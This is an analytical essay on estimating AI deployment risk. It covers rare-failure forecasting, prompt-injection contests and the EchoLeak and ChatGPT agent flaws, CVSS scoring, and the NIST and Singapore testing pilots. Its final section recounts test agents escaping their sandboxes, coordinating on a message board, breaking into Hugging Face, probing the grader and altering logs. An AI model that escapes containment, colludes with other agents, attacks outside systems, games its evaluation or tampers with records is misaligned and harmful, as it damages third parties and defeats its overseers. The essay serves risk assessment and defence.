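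In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), who work in banking and insurance, calculate expected loss by multiplying the frequency of each response by its cost. They estimate the frequencies by giving a model the same prompt many times, and acknowledge that rare responses may never appear. For example, a response that costs $10 million and occurs once in 100,000 queries adds $100 to the expected loss per query. A sample of 1,000 responses has a 99% chance of missing it, in which case the calculation would leave out that $100.

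### What developers report

In 2026, OpenAI publishes estimated failure rates for ordinary use, including in its system card for GPT-5.4, and it has checked forecasts of this kind against real traffic. It offers no such estimates for failures rarer than its limit of one in 200,000 messages, and relies on red-teaming and targeted analysis instead. Williams and colleagues mention that later versions could oversample conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correct for the oversampling, which is the idea behind importance sampling. Eight of the ten researchers behind the 2025 forecasting method worked at Anthropic and tested it on the company's own models, but they presented it as research, not as part of a launch decision.

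A developer can report more about failures it has never seen without using any of the newer methods. It could state how many tests it ran, where the queries came from, the upper limit this puts on the failure rate, and how many failures that would allow at the expected volume. For example, if a failure never appeared in 600,000 replayed messages, its rate is probably below one in 200,000. At a billion messages a day, that still allows up to 5,000 failures a day, and whoever approves the launch would have to decide whether the other safeguards could handle that many.

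## Prompt injection: the same finding in two deployments

Forecasts of rare failures are less reliable when someone is trying to cause the failure, and with some products that person doesn't need an account. For example, anyone who knows a user's email address can send text to an assistant that reads the user's email. *Prompt injection* means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them.

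Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they receive the user's request and the material they are working on as one stream of text. An *agent* is a model that acts through other software, for example by sending email or changing files. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of the security company Aim Security, called this mixing of trusted and untrusted data "the basic design flaw" of AI agents in an interview with Goldman for *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025).

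The harm a successful injection can do depends on the agent's permissions. If an assistant can only summarise a web page, the attacker can make it give the user a false summary. If it can also open the user's files and send messages, the attacker may get the files. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, uses "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. An organisation whose assistant reads outside mail cannot keep all hostile text away from it, but can limit the private data it may open or stop it from sending data out. Even then, an attacker could make the assistant delete or alter whatever it has permission to change.

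### The agent competition of 2025

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI held a public contest to attack AI agents, with sponsorship from UK AISI and several developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models. The organisers invented 44 scenarios with simulated tools and gave each agent rules to follow. In one scenario, a participant got a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records.

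Each scenario had written criteria for a violation. An automated judge applied them first, and participants who disagreed could appeal to experts from the UK and US government institutes. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, about one in 29. Every model failed repeatedly, across all the kinds of behaviour the organisers targeted.

The paper's average success rate is 12.7%, much higher than one in 29. This rate is successes per user session, not per attempt, and a session can apparently include several attempts. The rate was 27.1% when the attack arrived in material the agent read and 5.7% when the participant typed it to the agent directly. (The paper calls both prompt injection.) The average is therefore a poor guide for an email assistant, whose attackers would mostly be outsiders sending it material. However, part of the gap between the two rates may come from differences between the scenarios.

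All 22 models failed, so a deployer could not have made an agent safe just by choosing the right one of them. It has to plan for injections that succeed. But the result gives very little information about how often they will. Each model faced about 82,000 attempts on average, or roughly 1,900 per scenario. If only one attempt in 500 worked, there would still be a 98% chance of at least one success in a given scenario. A model on which one attempt in five worked would also be counted as failing, although attacks on it would succeed a hundred times as often.

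The contest also couldn't measure damage, since the tools were simulated. Some of the $171,800 in prizes depended on the number of successful attacks, so participants had a reason to repeat whatever worked.

The researchers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them against 19 models. With one attack attempt per scenario, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attempts, most models broke the rules in nearly every scenario. These figures apply to an attacker who starts with attacks that have already worked on some model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini also failed, even though they had not been in the contest and so nobody had designed these attacks for them.

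### What repeated attempts achieve

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on Gray Swan's next contest, which had stricter rules. Only attacks that arrived in outside material counted. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and concealed it in its final answer to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Every model failed again, but the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

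If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker making ten attempts would have a 5% chance of succeeding at least once against Opus 4.5 and a 59% chance against Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 100 attempts, the chances would be 39% and almost 100%. The contest results partly support this assumption, because successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, with no sign of levelling off.

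But an attack's chance of success varied widely across tasks. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in 37 scenarios, an average of 324 each. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, about seven scenarios should have had no successful attacks, but 24 had none. Participants could choose their scenarios, so some of those 24 may have had fewer attempts. Still, a deployer should ask for the attack success rate on tasks like its own. Opus 4.5 failed in 1.1% of attempts when it operated a computer through screenshots and in 0.6% when it called software tools directly. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 16.2% and 8.9%.

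Dziemian and colleagues rightly warn against treating their rates as measures of security in real deployments. They describe the rates as an upper bound, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. But the 0.5% is low partly because it includes every failed experiment by every participant. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same models, those against the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. An attacker who can experiment on a private copy of a product, and then send only the finished attack, could do far better than 0.5%.

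Attacks developed against one model can also work on others. The 44 collected attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, a weaker open model, worked on Opus 4.5. A deployer using a less resistant model therefore has to consider attacks that people developed against more resistant ones.

Newer models can be more resistant. Of the collected attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of these models date from 2025, though, so a company choosing a model in late 2026 needs results for the version it will use.

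### Flaws in two released products

In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two conventional software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent. CAISI at first thought they were useless to attackers because the product's other protections blocked them. It then combined the vulnerabilities with a prompt injection that got past those protections. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day and reported that the combined attack worked about 50% of the time.

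In certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. With the same flaws and the same 50% figure, this would have been a nuisance for someone logged in only to a newspaper, but could have been very expensive for someone logged in to a company's payment system.

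Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, and named it EchoLeak. An attacker only had to send an email containing instructions. Copilot could then follow them, search the recipient's internal files and disclose what it found, without the recipient clicking anything. Gruss told Goldman that his team had spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned. The team reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May. By the time Aim published its findings on 11 June, Microsoft had finished fixing the flaw in its own service, and customers had nothing to install.

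There is no known victim. Microsoft said that its customers were unaffected and that nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. GCVE's public database entry *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also recorded no exploitation. But Gruss said that Copilot would have concealed where its instructions came from, so a victim might not have noticed, and the absence of complaints would be weak evidence. A search of Microsoft's logs would be much stronger evidence, but Microsoft did not explain in its statement to Goldman how it checked.

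The repair did not end this type of problem. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* describes a later command-injection flaw in Copilot that also let an attacker obtain information. Microsoft says it has fully mitigated the flaw.

### What a severity score leaves out

Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scale for ranking software flaws.

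An assessor using version 3.1 starts with how easy the flaw is to exploit: whether an attacker can reach it over a network, how complex the attack is, and whether it requires an account or an action by the user. The assessor then rates the effect on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system, and decides whether the damage can extend beyond the vulnerable component. Standard formulas turn these ratings into numbers. For EchoLeak, Microsoft's ratings gave 3.9 for exploitability and 4.7 for impact. When damage can spread to other components, the formula adds the two and multiplies by 1.08:

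*(3.9 + 4.7) × 1.08 ≈ 9.3*

The US National Vulnerability Database scored the same flaw at 7.5. It agreed on exploitability, but judged that the attack could not alter data or affect other components, which reduced the impact to 3.6 and removed the multiplier. Neither body's score includes an estimate of how often Copilot would follow instructions in a hostile email.

CVSS has no suitable place for that estimate. The nearest rating is attack complexity, which can only be low or high. If Microsoft had chosen high for EchoLeak, the score would have dropped from 9.3 to 7.5, whether the attack worked half the time or once in 200 tries. Two levels may be enough for a conventional software flaw, which usually behaves the same way whenever the right conditions are present, but an injection can succeed once and fail the next time with the same text.

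The base score is also supposed to describe qualities that stay constant over time and across organisations, but an agent's resistance to injection can change when the developer updates the model or the deployer changes its standing instructions, even if the rest of the software stays the same. Scoring flaws separately can also understate the risk they pose in combination. Before CAISI combined the two ChatGPT agent flaws with an injection, anyone scoring each flaw on its own would probably have ranked both near the bottom of the list.

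FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states in a heading that the base score "Measures Severity, not Risk". Assessors can add ratings for current threats and for their own environment, which, as the security company Rapid7 (2023) notes, only the organisation using the software can provide. These ratings help adjust a ranking, but they don't predict the number of incidents. Microsoft's entry for EchoLeak records that no working exploit was known and that an official fix existed. Under the version 3.1 formula, this lowers the score only to 8.1, even though the flaw no longer exists in the product.

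### Two proposed replacements

Pinacho-Davidson's proposed CVSS-inspired scale for language models builds on *A Proposal for Evaluating the Operational Risk for ChatBots* (2025). In that paper, Pinacho-Davidson, Gutierrez and colleagues added a risk metric to Garak, an open-source program that automatically attacks chatbots, and tried it on several systems that retrieve documents to answer questions. In his later proposal, he would have such programs apply increasing degrees of manipulation to show how much pressure a model withstands, which is more informative than rating complexity as either low or high.

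He also wants applications to produce a digitally signed report with every important answer, listing the sources and components that contributed to it. After a suspected injection, an investigator could use the report to find the document that contained the injected instructions. However, he rates failures that require deliberate manipulation as less severe, which seems wrong for an agent that reads outside mail, because the user can suffer an injection during ordinary use.

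The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, has drafted AIVSS, a system for scoring flaws in agents. Version 0.8 starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adjusts it for the current threat, existing safeguards and ten factors that can make a flaw worse in an agent. These factors include autonomy, memory and unpredictable behaviour, according to the security company Lakera. Each organisation does the AI-specific part of the calculation for its own system, so two deployers can give the same flaw different scores.

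This is a better way to decide what to fix first, but the result is still a score, and OWASP cautions against treating ranks as measured quantities. A flaw that scores 8 is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 4, and a company can't use either score to estimate how many incidents to expect.

OWASP's ranking of threats has a similar limit. Its 2026 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models put prompt injection first for the third time, despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Attacks may be rare so far, or victims may not notice them, and a company cannot tell from the ranking which explanation applies to its own product. In October, OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) made impact assessment one of the eight phases of a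 red-team exercise, between the attack and the report. Testers can only do that phase properly if the deployer tells them what the agent is allowed to read and do.

### A worked example

Suppose a red team finds that 10% of injections succeed against a model, and that the other safeguards miss 20% of the successful ones. Two companies each use this model for an assistant. One assistant reads incoming email, and the other reads internal documents. All the numbers are invented.

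| Quantity | Email assistant | Document assistant | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items read per year | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | Deployer |
| Share of items that are hostile | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Deployer |
| Hostile items per year | 1,000 | 1 | Calculated |
| Chance that an injection succeeds | 10% | 10% | Developer, or a test of the deployer's product |
| Chance that safeguards miss it | 20% | 20% | Whoever runs each safeguard |
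| Expected incidents per year | 20 | 0.02 | Calculated |

On average, the email assistant has 20 incidents a year and the document assistant has one every 50 years. The red-team finding is the same for both, but the expected number of incidents differs by a factor of 1,000 because the email assistant reads ten times as many items and each is 100 times as likely to be hostile.

Which assistant is more dangerous also depends on how much each incident costs. If the email assistant can only sort messages and draft replies, and an average incident costs $500, its expected loss is $10,000 a year. If the document assistant can open merger plans and send messages outside the company, an incident might cost $5 million. Its expected loss would then be $100,000 a year, ten times as much as the email assistant's, despite far fewer incidents.

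Only the deployer knows how much its assistant reads, who can put text in front of it, which files it can open, which actions need a person's approval and how much harm a leak would do. Some of these facts are easy to look up, but the share of hostile items is much harder to estimate, especially when it is very small. Suppose the second company inspects 3,000 internal documents and finds nothing hostile. By the rule of three, up to one in 1,000 could still be hostile, which would mean 100 hostile documents and two incidents a year instead of 0.02. The company would do better to work out who can add documents, because the collection is not really internal if, for example, suppliers can upload invoices to the same folder.

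The deployer needs the developer to report the test conditions along with the 10%, including the tasks and which safeguards were switched on. It also needs to know how often finished attacks succeed when reused. If attackers send the email assistant only polished attacks that work half the time, the 20 incidents become 100. The 20% should be measured on injections that have already succeeded against the model, since these may also be unusually good at evading filters.

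The number of incidents also depends on how quickly a flaw is repaired. If a single flaw caused all 20 of the email assistant's yearly incidents, about eight would occur before a repair that took five months, as with EchoLeak, and about 0.05 before a repair made within a day, like OpenAI's. The deployer should also ask the developer for advance notice of model updates, so that it can repeat the tests.

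If a developer refuses to provide any of this, the deployer can assume that every injection gets past the model and rely only on safeguards it has tested itself. If those safeguards still miss 20% of injections, the email assistant would have 200 incidents a year, with an expected loss of $100,000, and the document assistant would have 0.2, with an expected loss of $1 million. The company using the document assistant could reduce its loss without knowing more about the model, by removing the assistant's ability to send messages outside the company.

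## Testing applications in use: the NIST and Singapore pilots

A deployer that cannot rely on its supplier's test results has to test its own application, but it may have nobody who can do so. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, 2025) point out that most people able to run large red-team exercises work for AI developers, and that companies building on a model may simply trust it to be safe enough. Two governments have run public pilots to address this problem. In autumn 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested applications in three ways and combined the results. In spring 2025 Singapore paired companies that use AI with specialist testers.

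### NIST's three levels of testing

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of the NIST programme of the same name. Five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks. In TV Spoilers, the application had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot. In Meal Planner, it had to keep to the user's diet, and in Pathfinder, it had to give accurate travel advice.

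NIST used these harmless tasks as substitutes for riskier ones. For example, spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information, and made-up landmarks stood in for any falsehood a model states confidently. An application violated its *guardrails*, the rules for its task, if it released prohibited content or withheld permitted content.

| Level | Who tested | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Usually one engineer with a script | Sent fixed prompts, such as a request for hamburgers that suit someone with a nut allergy |
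| Red-teaming | Members of the public | Tried to break the guardrails, then reported how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked |
| Field testing | People acting as ordinary users | Planned a meal or a trip, or asked about a series, for as long as they liked, then rated the application |

Any adult living in the United States could join the red-teaming, and 457 people enrolled, according to Kennedy and colleagues. The published scores use ratings from only 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers. Seven annotators also read the dialogues from all three levels and judged them against written criteria.

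Field testing is the level closest to deployment, and can show what people ask when nobody has told them to attack the system, and what responses they get. But an earlier NIST plan rightly called the setting "pseudo-real world conditions". The organisers set the tasks and used a questionnaire to ask people how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, which measures intention, not harm.

### Where red-team and field results diverged

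NIST converted all ratings and annotations to risk scores from 0 to 10, where 10 is the worst. An application's overall score is the highest of its scores from the three levels (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025, *Branching Out*). NIST (2025) published example results for three applications, one per task. In the table below, the last two columns average only the five items that annotators scored at every level, which cover risks, guardrail violations and usefulness. The model-testing score already includes only those five items.

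| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing | Red-teaming, shared items | Field testing, shared items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 3.04 | 2.13 |
| TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 3.74 | 2.88 |
| Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 3.41 | 2.84 |

On the questions common to field testing and red-teaming, red-teaming produced the higher risk score for every application. The published scores misleadingly make TV Spoilers look riskier in ordinary use than under attack. This is because the field score includes users' opinions of how helpful, complete and satisfying the answers were, and TV Spoilers got a middling 5.00 on all three. Red-teamers answered other questions instead.

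The same is true of guardrail violations alone. Red-team and field scores were 5.40 and 3.26 for TV Spoilers, 4.24 and 2.50 for Meal Planner, and 3.87 and 3.42 for Pathfinder. The gap may be smallest for Pathfinder because a travel assistant gets facts wrong without provocation, whereas a spoiler filter mostly fails when someone tries to make it fail. If so, red-team results would predict some kinds of failure in ordinary use better than others.

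The pilot's scores are not failure rates, so an assessor cannot divide one by the other to learn how many times more often attackers cause a violation. The scores also have no error margins, and some come from small samples. Greenberg and colleagues therefore use them to describe applications, not to rank them. NIST also warns against comparing the three applications, because each had a different task.

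Meal Planner scored much worse on scripted prompts than in the field. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three reasons: users missed problems that annotators noticed, the model handled automated prompts badly, or the prompts did not resemble real requests. The script also deliberately covered needs that few people have, including coeliac disease. If 1% of users have a condition that makes a wrong recipe dangerous, there is an 83% chance that none of 19 field testers has it. Scripted prompts may therefore give more useful warning than field testing of failures that harm only a few people.

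Field testers and annotators also disagreed. When asked whether the TV application had revealed spoilers, testers gave it a risk score of 0, the lowest possible, but annotators gave the field dialogues 3.26 for guardrail violations. Testers may not recognise a spoiler for a series they have not seen, and annotators also counted answers that withheld too much. A company that counts only complaints will therefore miss failures. OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o had a similar weakness because they relied on the reactions of people who enjoyed the model's flattery.

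Annotators can make mistakes too. In NIST's uncalibrated data, they found a violation in 29% of the judgements where they gave a clear yes or no, compared with 18% in the calibrated data. They could not decide in another 111 cases. If the two sets cover similar dialogues, much of the apparent failure rate depended on how strictly annotators read the rules, even for something as simple as a spoiler.

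NIST plans to add measures of uncertainty. In GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, a NIST official said that agencies and industries will later be able to adjust the scores to their own tolerance for risk. According to the evaluation plan, ARIA does not certify products.

The organisers also invited the best red-teamers to an in-person exercise in October 2024 to test models and applications from four owners. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, they found 139 new ways to break the systems, but the results were not published, reportedly because of political pressure. Companies using those products would have needed that information.

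### Singapore's pairs of deployers and testers

NIST gave every application one of three standard tasks, whereas Singapore started with products that companies already used. The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the pilot matched 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms from Singapore and eight other places. The pairs tested the finished applications in March and April, and the organisers published the lessons in May.

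Most applications combined several functions. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* counts 15 that summarised text, 13 that retrieved documents to answer questions, 12 that extracted data and 10 that held longer conversations.

One of the main lessons was that the choice of tests depends on the use, since a clinic can tolerate fewer errors than a customer-service chatbot. Another was that connecting a model to a company's data and software creates more places where something can go wrong. Suppose an assistant finds the right document 95% of the time, extracts the right figures from it 97% of the time and summarises them correctly 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole answer is right only about 90% of the time:

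*0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90*

A test of the model's summaries alone would have suggested an error rate of 2% instead of 10%. Testing each step separately would also show the deployer that the document search needs improving first.

The organisers wanted the pilot to help build a market for outside testing, so their approval of the approach is weak evidence that it reduces harm. Comparing incidents in tested and untested applications would provide better evidence.

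The pilot led to practical guidance. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* describes a consultation on a voluntary Starter Kit, which covers hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack. A short common list lets small companies begin testing without designing their own programme, though deployers would still have to add the dangers specific to their business. Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly* reports that Singapore opened a permanent "sandbox" in July 2025 to connect deployers with testers. Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI* reports that Singapore has since begun to test agents in a sandbox with Google.

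IMDA had already shown why testers should resemble an application's users. In late 2024 it ran a red-teaming challenge with the non-profit Humane Intelligence to test for bias across nine countries and languages. Kennedy and colleagues, some of whom organised it, argue that such public exercises bring in local norms that a developer's staff may not know. They say the results also provided data for new automated tests.

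### The case for testing whole systems

Researchers at Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers, want red-teaming research to move in the same direction. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight et al., 2025) argues that testers should test a product against its own safety specification instead of looking for violations of abstract ethical principles, because no single definition of harmful output fits every product. For example, a tool for novelists may need to write violent scenes that a children's mathematics tutor should refuse.

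A specification has to be concrete enough for testers to know when they have broken it. NIST's guardrails are concrete enough, and excessive caution also violates them. Wang and colleagues want testers to look beyond the specification too, since it may have gaps.

They also ask for realistic threat models. Many studies try to overcome a chatbot's refusals with a single message, which can understate the risk because real users can overcome them gradually over a long conversation. Other studies assume unlimited attempts, which can overstate the risk because a company can ban an attacker's account. But when people can download a model, testers should assume that attackers will retrain it to remove its refusals.

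By this standard, NIST's substitute tasks are a weak point. Attackers are unlikely to spend weeks trying to extract the ending of a sitcom, and developers train their models much harder to refuse weapons questions than to keep plots secret. TV Spoilers can test the measurement method, but its scores do not indicate how well the same application would protect medical records. Wang and colleagues accept substitutes where the real subject is too dangerous, but want researchers to report how far the test differs from reality. One difference is that a model may recognise that it is in an exercise and go along with it.

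They also warn against relying on success rates, because a team can lower the rate by making more failed attempts without making the product any less vulnerable.

Their last step is to test the whole *system*, meaning a product with its users, staff and monitoring, which is close to what a risk assessor calls a deployment. Testers also attack the monitoring by trying to complete a harmful task without anyone noticing. This would measure the chance that safeguards miss a failure, which is one of the hardest factors to estimate when calculating expected harm.

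Others have reached similar conclusions from practice. The first lesson in Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) is to understand what a system can do and where people will apply it. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or use sets of red-team prompts and concluded that these practitioners tend to overlook the context, the type of interaction and the specific users. If so, a deployer that runs a standard prompt set against its product may still be testing little more than the model.

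### What application tests miss

Testing every application takes a lot of labor. Greenberg and colleagues say their method may require a large investment in human studies and red-teaming, and Wang and colleagues say that building a realistic test environment for an agent takes a lot of engineering. Suppose 1,000 companies each build an application on the same model, and each test takes two people three weeks. Testing all the applications would take 6,000 person-weeks, and a model update could make many of the results obsolete. Fixed prompts are much less realistic, but a company can rerun them the same day.

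The results are also hard to compare, as NIST's warning shows. A buyer choosing between two models learns little from one company's test of a travel planner and another's test of a meal planner. The buyer needs results from the same test on both models, even if that test doesn't perfectly fit the buyer's product.

The most serious objection is that a meal planner might pass every test of its specification while the model underneath could help someone make a weapon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists ways to reach such a dangerous capability without going through any application's safeguards. An attacker could train away the model's refusals through a service that lets customers adapt it, or steal the model and remove its protections. Only tests of the model with its safeguards off can show what the attacker would gain.

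Strong outer layers can also hide a weak inner one, as the filters did in an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra until SecureBio tested it without them. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend testing safeguards both separately and together. Their argument is about priorities, and it is strongest for deployers, who control an application but not the model. Developers still have to test the model because their customers cannot do it for them.

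### What still requires monitoring after release

A field test of ARIA's size can reveal only common failures. If 19 people each use an application once and nothing goes wrong, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still about 15%. A larger field test would lower that limit, but its results can become outdated when users find new purposes for the product or the developer changes the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that systems that behave safely in simple, controlled settings can often fail in more complex ones.

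| What the assessor needs to know | Best evidence before release | What monitoring has to add |
|---|---|---|
| How often ordinary users meet a failure | Field tests, with annotators reading the dialogues | Rare failures and changes over time |
| How much effort an attacker needs | Red-teaming of the whole application | The number of attackers and their new methods |
| What the model could do without safeguards | The developer's tests of the model alone | Whether the safeguards are still working on all traffic |
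| How much harm follows | Judgements by specialists in the field | Actual losses, injuries and complaints |

Whether or not the law requires monitoring, a deployer can begin with a method from the ARIA pilot. Each month, it can have trained people score a random sample of real conversations by the same rules used before launch. If the share of violations is well above the field-test result, either the test was unrepresentative or something has changed. The sample has to be random because one drawn only from conversations that users report or filters flag would miss the failures nobody noticed.

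Monitoring also lets a company limit harm that builds up slowly. Wang and colleagues point out that if a few users make most of the harmful requests, finding and banning them prevents much of the damage, even when the model sometimes fails to refuse. They make an exception for harm that a single answer could cause. The company would find such an answer in its logs too late to prevent the harm, so it needs strong evidence about those failures from model tests and red-teaming before releasing the product.

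## Agents under test that reached real systems in 2026

Testing a model before release can harm people outside the company. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage.

### The Hugging Face breach

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a weakness in software to retrieve a "flag", a string of text that proves it got in. To find out the most its models could do, OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its products. It relied instead on sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but the sandboxes failed to contain the agents.

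OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, describes what the agents did and why. Two of the researchers work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did at the time |
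|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training left each other notes on a shared internal service and reached the internet; an internal team noticed | The leaders who later handled the July incident did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to ExploitGym agents that were using the service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
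| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed the service, and staff found that someone had gained administrator control | Rebuilt the service, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
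| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | Stopped the test, told Hugging Face and went public on 21 July |

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the new message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

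The agents also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used a stranger's account on another service to store material for the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

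Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked its models to the attack a week after it ended.

### Why the agents attacked

After reading the agents' messages and written reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main aim of the attack on Hugging Face was probably to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Early coverage, including Fortune (2026), had explained it as a search for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had also read the published ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check whether they had used the intended weakness. They hoped to find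 records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face that would help them fool this check.

OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags and passed, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The difference between the two explanations matters for prevention. If the agents had only been looking for answers, OpenAI could have removed much of the incentive by keeping the answers off the internet. But an agent trying to find out how it will be graded may search anywhere, including in systems unrelated to the test.

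Impossible tasks contributed to the problem. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and tasks from this group made up 93% of those agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to find and use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. In training, the research model had sometimes earned rewards for getting around restrictions when the proper tools were missing or broken, and this behaviour became more common during one of its training runs.

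In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part, and one called it "clearly unethical". But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. A threat model that assumes a malicious person would therefore not have covered this incident.

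The records may not be fully reliable. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' set of about 1,300 transcripts showed a clear interest in altering the record of their actions, and about 7% succeeded in small ways. Wijk and colleagues found only attempts to fool the scorer, not people, but could not rule out more sophisticated tampering. Their conclusions about motive are more reliable because they rest largely on the agents' reasoning, which the agents showed no interest in altering.

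### What the risk assessment left out

OpenAI isolated the agents partly because it knew they might try to make unauthorised connections. It had not planned adequately for the isolation to fail, or for separate agents to help one another after it failed.

OpenAI's formal risk decisions centred on release, since its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. A research prototype that nobody planned to release could therefore become highly capable without a launch review. Yet testing can be riskier than normal use, because the developer switches off safeguards and gives the model dangerous tasks. When estimating expected harm, an assessor should count both test runs and customers' conversations as exposures.

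The estimate also can't treat the agents as independent. Suppose one agent in 10,000 can find a way onto the internet by itself. Among 20,000 isolated agents, two would get out on average, and the chance that at least one does is about 86%. If one that escapes posts its method on a board that 1,200 others read, all of them may get out too. Testing one agent at a time could measure the 1-in-10,000 rate accurately and still miss the risk of a joint attack by hundreds.

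OpenAI argues that its products have protections that these tests lacked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. This is encouraging for customers, but a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven attackers out of 700, and a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials that the others used. The attack might never have grown with so few agents on the board, but OpenAI's figure isn't enough to tell.

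OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour, but did not run them on these tests. *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, by 杨, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated the system. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it improved them after the incident specifically to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in it. A better test would be an incident that the monitors' designers had not studied.

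### The warnings before July

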